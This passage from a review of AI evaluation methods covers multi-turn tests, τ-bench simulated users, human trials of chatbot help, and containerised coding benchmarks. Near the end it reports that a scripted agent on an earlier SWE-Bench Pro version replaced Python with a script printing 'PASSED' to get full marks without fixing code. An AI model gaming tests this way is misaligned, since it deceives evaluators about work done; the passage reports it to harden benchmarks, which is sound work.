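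An LLM judge then picks the better of the two replies. A win rate of 50% means the conversation made no difference overall, and a lower one means it made the replies worse. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and Qwen 3 8B 53.2%. Because the judge compares each model's replies with its own, differences in general ability largely cancel out. For example, GPT-5 Chat had the highest score against a fixed reference model, but its replies after a conversation did clearly worse than its single-message replies.

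TurnWise tests only whether a model answers well with other material in its context. This is narrower than what sharding tests, since the model never has to gather information or recover from its own mistakes. Reply length may also affect the judge's verdicts. Graf and colleagues correct for it when they compare models with the fixed reference, but use plain win rates when they compare a model with itself, so a model could lose simply because it answers more briefly late in a conversation.

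Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, object that sharding adds arbitrary noise, because the pieces don't come from anyone's attempt to communicate. In their games, two language models each have information the other lacks and must work together to find an answer. In one game, a player describes a photograph to a partner, who has to pick it out of six.

Each player gets 128 tokens in total, whether the conversation has 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With two turns, each player can send one message of up to 128 tokens, and with 16, each can send eight messages of up to 16 tokens. Players with more turns can always send a long message in pieces, so in principle they should never do worse, and they should do better if they use the replies well.

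The models mostly didn't improve with more turns. On questions about a pair of pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 61.5% at two turns to 58.8% at 16, although without reasoning it rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. In the picture-selection games, all five models got worse. They tended to stop early. On the photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when allowed 16. Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends.

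Scores rose clearly with more turns in only one game, in which players search for the one person listed in both of their databases. The extra turns mainly gave players more guesses. A program that proposed random entries improved in the same way, and at 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

### Changes in wording and scoring

All these comparisons can mislead if something besides the turns changes. Wording had a minor effect in Laban and colleagues' tests but a major one in Handa and Azad's. Across Handa and Azad's seven search methods, putting the shards into a single message lowered F1 by an average of 5.8 points, and spreading them over turns then raised it by 0.6. Without the single-message version, the conversation would have appeared to cause the whole loss.

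These effects depended heavily on the search method. With BM25, a standard word-matching method, the new wording lowered the score by 11.7 points, and spreading the task over turns restored 5.2 of them. Methods in which a language model first extracts names or keywords from the question lost at most 2.8 points from the new wording.

Still, the small gain from turns hides a harmful effect of conversation. Each turn brings another search and another chance to answer, and Handa and Azad count the best answer in the conversation. When they compared only cases in which both versions had found all the necessary documents, the sharded version scored 11.6 points lower. Laban and colleagues stop at the first correct answer, which also favours the sharded version, so this rule can't explain the fall they found.

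Scoring can even reverse the apparent effect of conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested language models as interpreters between two people. For each message, a language model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the translation keeps the right level of politeness, and an LLM judge marked the translation against it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash scored about 16 points higher in six-turn conversations than on single messages.

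However, the checklists for single messages had 16.2 requirements on average, compared with 5.5 per turn in conversations. In a small follow-up with five conversations per system, Haznitrama and Oh scored opening messages that also appeared in the single-message test. Scores were 22 to 24 points higher than the published ones with the conversation checklist, but within a few points of them with the original checklist. A larger run of about 125 conversations per system, with a more thorough conversation checklist, still left a gap of 6 to 9 points. Most of the apparent benefit of conversation therefore came from the scoring, and easier later messages may account for some of the rest.

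Haznitrama and Oh also compared prewritten conversations with live ones in which simulated users replied to the translations. Across two interpreters and six language pairs, only four of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, all in favour of the live version. They conclude that a script captures most of what a live simulation measures, at a fraction of the cost. This is plausible for interpreters, which can translate most messages with little context. Giving Flash Lite the earlier turns improved its score by at most 2.4 points.

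## Simulated users

Someone has to talk to the models to check whether their ranking on a static test stays the same in conversation, and recruiting people for every run is slow and expensive. Most interactive tests of customer-service agents use a simulated user instead. The best known is τ-bench (or tau-bench), whose original version has 115 tasks set at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

### How τ-bench works

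Each task begins with an instruction that only the simulated user sees. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from an order, a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he wants to exchange only the thermostat.

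The agent has to find this out by asking. It has the shop's policy and 13 tools for reading and changing a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A run goes as follows:

1. The software resets the database, gives the instruction to the simulated user, and gives the policy and tools to the agent.
2. The simulated user writes a message. The agent can call tools before it replies, and the simulated user then answers the reply.
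3. When the simulated user ends the conversation, the software compares the database with the one correct final state for the task.
4. The software also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer was supposed to learn, such as the total refund. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

The scoring needs no judge and is the same whichever way the agent got to the result, but it depends on the simulated user making the right requests. If the model playing Yusuf leaves out the thermostat, the final database will be wrong no matter how well the agent behaves.

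In these tasks, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers also have tools. When a customer's mobile data stops working, the agent can turn on roaming from the company's side, but only the simulated user can read the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. A small program simulates the phone, so the simulated user can look up the phone's state instead of making it up.

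Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the tool calls that repair it and a check that the repair worked. This gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. They also tested the agent without a simulated customer, giving it all the tools and a written summary of the problem, to measure the effect of having to guide a customer. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with the simulated customer than without, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

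Mistakes by the simulated user could explain a small part of this drop. Annotators found three conversations out of 50 in the telecom tasks where the simulated user had made the task impossible. At that rate, its mistakes would account for at most about six points of the drop. Annotators found mistakes of any kind in 16% of the telecom conversations, compared with 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline conversations, where the simulated user had no tools to keep it consistent with the facts.

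### The current version and faulty tasks

The company Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. Its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, describes a new banking test in which agents have to search 698 documents for the right procedure, and a voice test with accents, background noise and interruptions. The release also corrects many of the older airline, shop and telecom tasks, using fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and other outside contributors.

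The corrections matter when reading older scores. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon audited the original tasks in *SABER* (2025) and estimated that errors had limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. In one shop task, the answer key exchanged an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. In one airline task, the key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight without first making the change or cancellation that the policy requires. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26.

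Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions left out necessary details. For example, an instruction might tell the simulated user to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the answer key accepts only one. The simulated user then has to guess, so an agent that does exactly what the user asks can fail.

After repairs to the keys and instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-235B's from 49.3% to 58.5%, which moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first. The original order may have been partly due to chance, since the scores were only six points apart on 50 tasks, but chance is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 gained more than three times as much as Qwen3-235B.

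### Three demands on a simulated user

Even with perfect tasks, a simulated user can be unsuitable in several ways. Suppose the instruction in the lamp example tells it to ask for a refund and to give the order number only when asked. If it gives the number in its first message, it hasn't followed the instruction. It could also wait as instructed but still not behave like a person, for example by writing long, courteous paragraphs where real customers type "lamp broken want refund".

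Another requirement is that agents succeed as often with the simulated user as with people. Realistic behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. For example, a simulated user that explains itself unusually clearly but gives up unusually early might produce the right success rate by accident.

### Following instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested only whether simulated users follow their instructions. For each of 375 τ-bench tasks, including the new banking ones, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria from the simulated user's instructions, and a second model checked them. Claude Opus 4.8 then marked each conversation without being told which model had played the user. The *User Fidelity Score* is the share of conversations in which the simulated user met every criterion.

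This is a strict measure. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a simulated user that meets each one 97% of the time would score only about 0.84 if its failures were independent. Of the seven models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.864, and GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest, at 0.599.

The agent was always GPT-5.5, but its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the user. Each user model was run once on each task, which gives each average a standard error of about two points, so chance can't explain the 15-point range. In 24.4% of the agent's successful attempts, the simulated user had broken its instructions.

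Some of these failures are much easier to detect from the pass rate than others. When the simulated user abandoned or changed its goal, the agent's pass rate was 51.5 points lower on average. The most common failure, giving information before the agent asked for it, lowered the pass rate by only 4.3 points on average. In successful attempts where this happened, the agent made about one fewer tool call. It got the same credit for less work, and the test no longer measured whether it asks the right questions, as it was meant to.

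The fidelity scores depend on one model, which both writes the criteria and judges whether each conversation meets them. Jain and Sandhu compared its verdicts with the tool calls in 658 telecom conversations. The simulated user had skipped a required action in 54 of them, but the model had passed 23 of those 54 on every criterion. Counting the skipped actions lowers the telecom scores by one to seven points and does not change the ranking.

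### Success rates with people

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first ran all 115 shop tasks with four different models simulating the customer, which changed the agent's success rate by up to 8.9 percentage points. The rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

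For the comparison with people, they chose 18 of these tasks. They had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, and they picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Each participant played the customer in a chat window for four of the tasks.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, only about five points below its 50% success rate with simulated users on the same 18 tasks. The tasks were chosen to produce that 50% rate and deliberately included many hard ones, so the 45.2% should not be compared with the 67–76% above.

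The differences at each difficulty level were larger, averaging 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where all five simulated attempts had failed, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where three of the five had succeeded. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

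Part of this pattern would appear even if simulated users were perfect stand-ins for people, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. A task that the agent normally passes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and landing in the 0% group. On new attempts, the agent will on average do better on tasks in the 0% group and worse on tasks in the 100% group, whether the user is a person or the same simulated user. This effect is called *regression to the mean*.

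The size of this effect depends on the tasks' underlying success rates, which nobody knows. If every rate between 0 and 1 were equally common, a task with k successes in five attempts would have an expected rate of (k + 1)/7. The expected rate for the 0% group would be 14%, nearly half of the 30.8% observed with people. For the 60% group it would be 57%, which accounts for only three points of the 21-point gap. Even a simulated user that matched people perfectly would appear to be off by almost nine points on average across the six levels.

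Another of Seshadri and colleagues' results fits this explanation. When they told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, which they attribute to the change of prompt. But under the same assumption about success rates, repeating the runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 on average. A fresh set of runs with the original prompt would have separated the effect of the new prompt from the variation between runs. The gap at 60% probably needs another explanation, though with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have caused it.

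The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). All participants drew their tasks from the same 18, so regression to the mean can't explain the differences between groups. The gap between these two groups remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% to 33.4%, although only 22 of the AAVE speakers were in this age group. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

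The study shows that a single success rate measured with simulated users can hide large differences between the people an agent serves. Because it recruited participants by race and dialect together, it can't show that the agent misunderstood the dialect.

People playing customers are also an imperfect standard. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulated users. Some participants may have misread or forgotten part of their instructions, which described someone else's order. Real customers are less likely to forget which item they wanted to return, so success rates with them could be higher than 45.2%.

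### Behaving like people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compared simulated users with people on behaviour as well as success rates. In it, 451 people in the United States played the customer across all 165 original τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people did each task and then rated the agent in a survey. Zhou and colleagues also ran the tasks with 31 models as the customer, and combined six comparisons of the models with the people into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100.

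| Component | What it compares | Result for people | Result for one simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 29.0% of messages have three words or fewer | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | How much detail the user gives, and how early | 2.6 names, numbers or other identifiers per message | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and objections | 7.3% of messages express uncertainty | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
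| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan | 8.4% of messages change the plan | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rate at five levels of difficulty | Average gap of 0.081 between groups of people | 0.119 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Evaluation | Survey ratings of the agent | Agreement of 97.4 between groups of people | 74.3 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

The first four components consist of several measures each. If a measure is M for the simulated user and H for people, its score is

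100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives GPT-4o a score of 48. The index is the average of the six components, with the calibration gap converted so that higher is better. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any model, 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

Communication style alone accounts for about seven of the 17 points between them. This component counts features such as dashes and short replies, which might have little effect on whether an agent can exchange a thermostat. The measure of reactions to errors is also rough, because it counts words such as "instead" in every message, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

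A simulated user can score well on one component of the index and poorly on another. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, the calibration gaps were 0.081 and 0.086, about the same as between groups of people, but the overall indexes were only 60.3 and 61.9. Success rates with these models were close to those with people, although the models did not behave much like people. An evaluator who needs only realistic success rates or only realistic behavior should therefore look at the component that measures it instead of the index.

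The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, reaching up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues say simulated users create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, stay cooperative after mistakes and rarely get frustrated. In one return, a person answered a request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote in full sentences and needed three.

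The behaviour and the higher success rates are well documented, but the study didn't test whether one causes the other. There is some reason to doubt it, because in Jain and Sandhu's results, simulated users that volunteered information early did not raise GPT-5.5's pass rate on average. Cooperation after mistakes might matter more. Participants' mistakes could also have lowered the human figure, although Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out conversations in which people played the role badly.

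Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so a low success rate does not show that a simulated user is realistic.

The surveys also give reason to question τ-bench's automatic scoring. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. The association between the software's pass/fail results and people's judgements of success was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

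The software may still have been right in most of these disagreements, because customers can't see the database and may be happy to get a refund the policy forbids. But some disagreements probably come from faulty answer keys, since this was the uncorrected version of the benchmark. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were also nearly the same whether the software had passed or failed the conversation, so a shop that cares about these has to measure them separately.

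### Where the two studies agree

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 from the shop | All 165 from the shop and the airline |
| People | United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria | United States |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% in the United States | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50% on the same tasks, by design | Up to 77.8% |
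| How they set difficulty | Five runs with one simulated user | Average over all the simulated users |

Both studies found that simulated users are much more polite than people and that success rates with them are an unreliable estimate of success rates with people. Zhou and colleagues mainly report that success rates with simulated users are too high overall, while Seshadri and colleagues find them too low on the hardest tasks. Zhou and colleagues' difficulty levels are less prone to regression to the mean, because each is an average over many more runs. Their study also compared groups of people with each other, which shows how large a gap to expect from chance and ordinary differences between people.

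The studies' findings about length also conflict. Seshadri and colleagues' participants wrote nearly as many words per message as the simulated user, and their conversations were about as long. Zhou and colleagues found simulated users too wordy. The difference could come from the agents, from the models playing the user or from the instructions to participants.

Neither study found a simple remedy. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration gap grew from 0.18 to 0.29. When Seshadri and colleagues asked for less politeness, simulated success rates moved closer to those of some groups and further from those of others.

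### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are cheap, fast and available whenever a developer wants to test a change. Barres and colleagues ran each shop, airline and telecom task once for about $40 in total, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the user. Despite their findings, Zhou and colleagues defend simulated users for repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents.

Simulated users are easiest to defend when only the agent changes. If a shop edits its agent's prompt and success falls from 80% to 60% over many runs with the same simulated user, tasks and settings, the edit has probably broken something. Transcripts can also reveal faults that would matter with any customer, such as the agent giving a refund above its limit.

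Simulation is weaker for choosing between agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Neither their study nor Seshadri and colleagues' had people test more than one agent, so neither shows how often simulated users rank agents correctly. An agent that is better at getting missing information from customers could score no higher in simulation if the simulated customer always volunteers it.

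The defence doesn't cover the success rate itself. A score of 75% in simulation doesn't mean that 75% of customers will get what they came for, that they will be satisfied, or that the agent will work equally well for speakers of different dialects. Readers also can't safely compare two published scores obtained with different simulated users, since Jain and Sandhu's 15-point range came from a single agent.

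## Tests with real people

An evaluator who doesn't trust a simulated user can recruit people instead. In the human studies with τ-bench, people played customers and the software scored the agent. But many people ask a language model for help and then decide for themselves. In that case the evaluator can score what the person and the model achieve together, their *joint performance*.

Suppose a new employee at the shop decides 60% of refund requests correctly alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone decides 80% correctly. The employee has gained 15 points, a difference often called *uplift*, but the shop would do five points better by letting the model decide alone. A claim that people and AI work well together therefore means little unless the reader knows whether their joint score is being compared with the person's score or the model's.

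Results like this are common. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, mostly on older systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people alone did better than the AI alone, people with AI tended to do better than either. When the AI alone did better, people with AI tended to do worse than the AI.

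### Benchmark questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people alone, models alone and people using models on the same 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The questions covered maths at three levels, physics and moral judgement. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some had to try each of the nine alone first, while others could go straight to the chatbot. Including two pilot studies, the dataset has 7,336 conversations.

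Chang and colleagues also tested each model alone, 50 times per question. In the *letter-only* version, the model could reply only with A, B, C or D. In the *free-text* version, it could answer in any form, and GPT-4o then extracted the chosen option. The table shows some of the results. Its letter-only scores come from prompts that included five example questions, and its joint scores come from people who used the chatbot from the start.

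| Subject and model | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school maths, GPT-4o | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| High school maths, Llama | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral judgement, GPT-4o | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Moral judgement, Llama | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% |

Across all subjects and both models, the letter-only score differed from the joint score by 21 points on average, and the free-text score by 10. Across individual questions, the correlation between free-text and joint accuracy was only about 0.45. It would have been 0.88 or higher if the two had differed only by chance.

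One reason is that people rarely used the chatbot the way a benchmark does. In only 34% of conversations, the person gave the chatbot the question nearly word for word, got an answer and submitted it. Chang and colleagues also looked at conversations where people answered incorrectly with GPT-4o's help, on questions it always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in just 36% of these conversations. The person had often asked a related question that left out something essential.

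The study's design contributed to this. Chang and colleagues blocked copying and pasting in the interface because they wanted to imitate someone with a question in their head. A student with a worksheet could paste in the whole problem, so the free-text score is probably the better guide for that student.

The gap between the two models also shrank, from 25 points when they answered alone in free text to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when people tried the question first. GPT-4o was still ahead, but a buyer looking only at the model-alone scores would have overestimated the benefit of paying for it.

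Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed these data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* and report that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which they put at 71% accuracy. Averaging Chang and colleagues' results over the 396 questions gives the same 71% for GPT-4o when it could answer only with a letter, but 87% for free text and 78% for people with GPT-4o. People with GPT-4o therefore did better than the letter-only version but worse than the free-text version, which could work through the problem. People who went straight to Llama averaged 69%, ahead of both its letter-only score of 39% and its free-text score of 64%.

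Another of their findings, which doesn't depend on that baseline, is that people's skill at answering alone correlated only moderately with their skill at answering with a chatbot. The correlation was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. A joint score therefore depends partly on who took part, and screening participants by how well they do alone won't fully control for that.

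Chang and colleagues also used their data to train a simulated user. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. Before training, the simulated user made too few of the mistakes that people make. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between simulated and real joint accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. The free-text score, which comes from asking the model directly without a simulated user, already had a correlation of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. For Llama, the trained simulator predicted joint accuracy only slightly better than the free-text score did.

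### A randomised trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (Nature Medicine, February 2026), reports a trial of language models helping the public with medical decisions. Such decisions have much higher stakes than a maths question, where a wrong answer costs a study participant ten cents. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial as the largest user study of language models for this purpose.

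Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each of 1,298 participants in the UK played the patient in up to two of them. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it named any one of them.

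Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of participants using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for participants using them. The control group did no better or worse than those participants at choosing a course of action.

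The 60-point gap was in naming conditions. The gap in deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient, was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show how often the model mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation, so the loss can be split into two parts.

| A relevant condition was named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
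|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The drop from the top row to the middle one happened because the models often didn't get the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of the models' inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which a good doctor would have asked about.

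The drop to the bottom row happened after the model had made a useful suggestion. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

The scoring rule accounts for part of this second drop. Since one match was enough, a longer list was more likely to succeed. Someone who kept 1.33 out of 2.21 suggestions at random would keep any particular one about 60% of the time, lowering the average in the middle row from 69% to roughly 41%. Participants did somewhat worse than this rough estimate, even though they could add their own ideas.

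### What exams and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Some of these exam scores are based on very few questions, with only six about tinnitus, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

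The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were all right or all wrong about the course of action.

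Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people choosing a course of action, and there was no visible relationship for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, so there could still be a moderate relationship. Bean and colleagues also tried only one simulator and one prompt. The result is good evidence against trusting an untested simulated patient, but a better one may be possible, and ChatBench gives some reason to think training the simulator would help.

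### Does the gap persist with newer models?

The trial compared chatbots with web search, so it can't show that chatbots are worse than no help. Participants were also acting as patients, reading their symptoms from a page that deliberately included irrelevant details. A real patient can check whether it hurts to breathe in, but may also be frightened or in pain, so it's hard to say which way the acting biased the results.

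The most obvious limitation is the age of the models, since the conversations took place between August and October 2024. But a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily help its users much more, because the models tested already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, which leaves about five percentage points to gain. Most of any improvement would have to come from asking better questions and explaining the answers more clearly.

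Some evidence suggests that newer models still don't ask patients enough questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague opening messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" to current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In 9 of 12 cases, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the first replies did this. The demonstration was small and used four scripted patients rather than real ones, but it suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix.

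Most trials with people and newer models have covered other subjects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology expertise difficult questions and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others could use only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. The models alone often scored higher than the people using them.

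Results were less impressive in practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to models did not raise the share of novices who finished the procedures. It did help them get further, and on one task they needed less time and fewer attempts. Participants who used the models more did not perform better.

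In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where people could improve on GPT-5-mini. They collected answers from over 420 participants and used software to choose between the human and AI answers based on how confident each was. This method scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. The study involved no conversations, so it offers little evidence about how well people get information from a chatbot.

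So people using newer models still often do worse than the models alone. The finding that a chatbot is no better than web search doesn't hold in general, since Zhang and colleagues found large gains, though their participants had far more time and several models to compare. None of these trials repeats Bean and colleagues' trial with newer models, so we don't know how large the gap is for medical advice today.

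Trials are harder to compare across generations of models when they don't identify the exact model tested. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) examined publications that named at least one family of models. Half of the 58 randomised trials gave a version, an access date or some other detail that would identify the system, while 83.4% of the 574 studies that compared models did so.

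### Testing on live traffic

Participants in all these trials worked on assigned problems. To see how people use a model on their own problems, an evaluator has to study a product in use, which is called testing on *live traffic*. One version is a public site where visitors vote for the better of two answers. A company can also examine its logs, or send a random half of its customers to a new model and compare the outcomes.

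*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyzes logs of all 116,890 consultations that users completed between late January and early August 2025 on Symptomate, a free public website for checking symptoms. The users were unpaid and reported their own symptoms rather than assigned ones. They could use either a traditional questionnaire or a chat based on a language model. The logs record their symptoms, the advice they got and what they said they would do next.

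No trial with actors could supply this, and the sample is about 90 times as large as Bean and colleagues'. But users chose between the questionnaire and the chat themselves, so any difference in outcomes may come from differences between the people who chose each. The data also leave out people who gave up halfway, and the tool may have served them worst. Users who said they intended to see a doctor may not have gone. The site was not attached to a health system and the logs were stripped of identifying details, which protects users but makes it hard to find out whether the advice was right.

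Random assignment would prevent self-selection. If the shop sent a random half of its customers to a new agent, the two groups would be comparable, so a difference in complaints or repeat refund requests would be good evidence about the agent. The shop still couldn't rerun a live conversation, and mistakes would cost real money, so the new agent should first pass its tests in simulation and with recruited participants.

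## Software environments and scaffolds for testing agents

Agents change the software they work on, so an evaluator has to reset it after each attempt. For example, if one agent fixes a bug, the evaluator has to restore the faulty version before testing another agent on it.

### One attempt at a coding task

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a benchmark of 642 tasks in which an agent changes a real software project. In one of them, a program called vuls has to report an application's name. If it falls back on the name of the application's folder, it should leave off the ending ".app". An attempt at such a task runs as follows:

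1. The evaluation harness starts a *container*, an isolated set of files and programs that behaves much like a separate computer. It creates the container from a saved image, which holds the project as it was before the change.
2. The scaffold gives the model the instruction and a description of its tools. In mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, the only tool is a command line.
3. The model writes a command, such as a search for ".app" in the code. The scaffold runs the command in the container and adds the output to the prompt. The model then reads a file, edits it, runs some tests and so on.
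4. The attempt ends when the model announces that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or text.
5. The harness saves the agent's edits, applies them to a fresh copy of the image and runs tests that the agent has never seen. A folder called "Sample.app" should now produce the name "Sample".
6. The harness deletes the containers, and the next attempt starts from the original image.

The earlier version of the benchmark ran the hidden tests in the container the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without editing any of the project's code. Agents can also interfere with the tests by accident, for example by leaving compiled files that make the scorer run the old code.

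Evaluators also need a rule for attempts that end early. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) scored attempts that reached a limit the same way as any others, and most of those that reached a limit failed. They excluded attempts cut short by infrastructure faults.

### From imitations to the live web

Environments range from simple imitations, which evaluators control completely, to the live web, which they hardly control at all.

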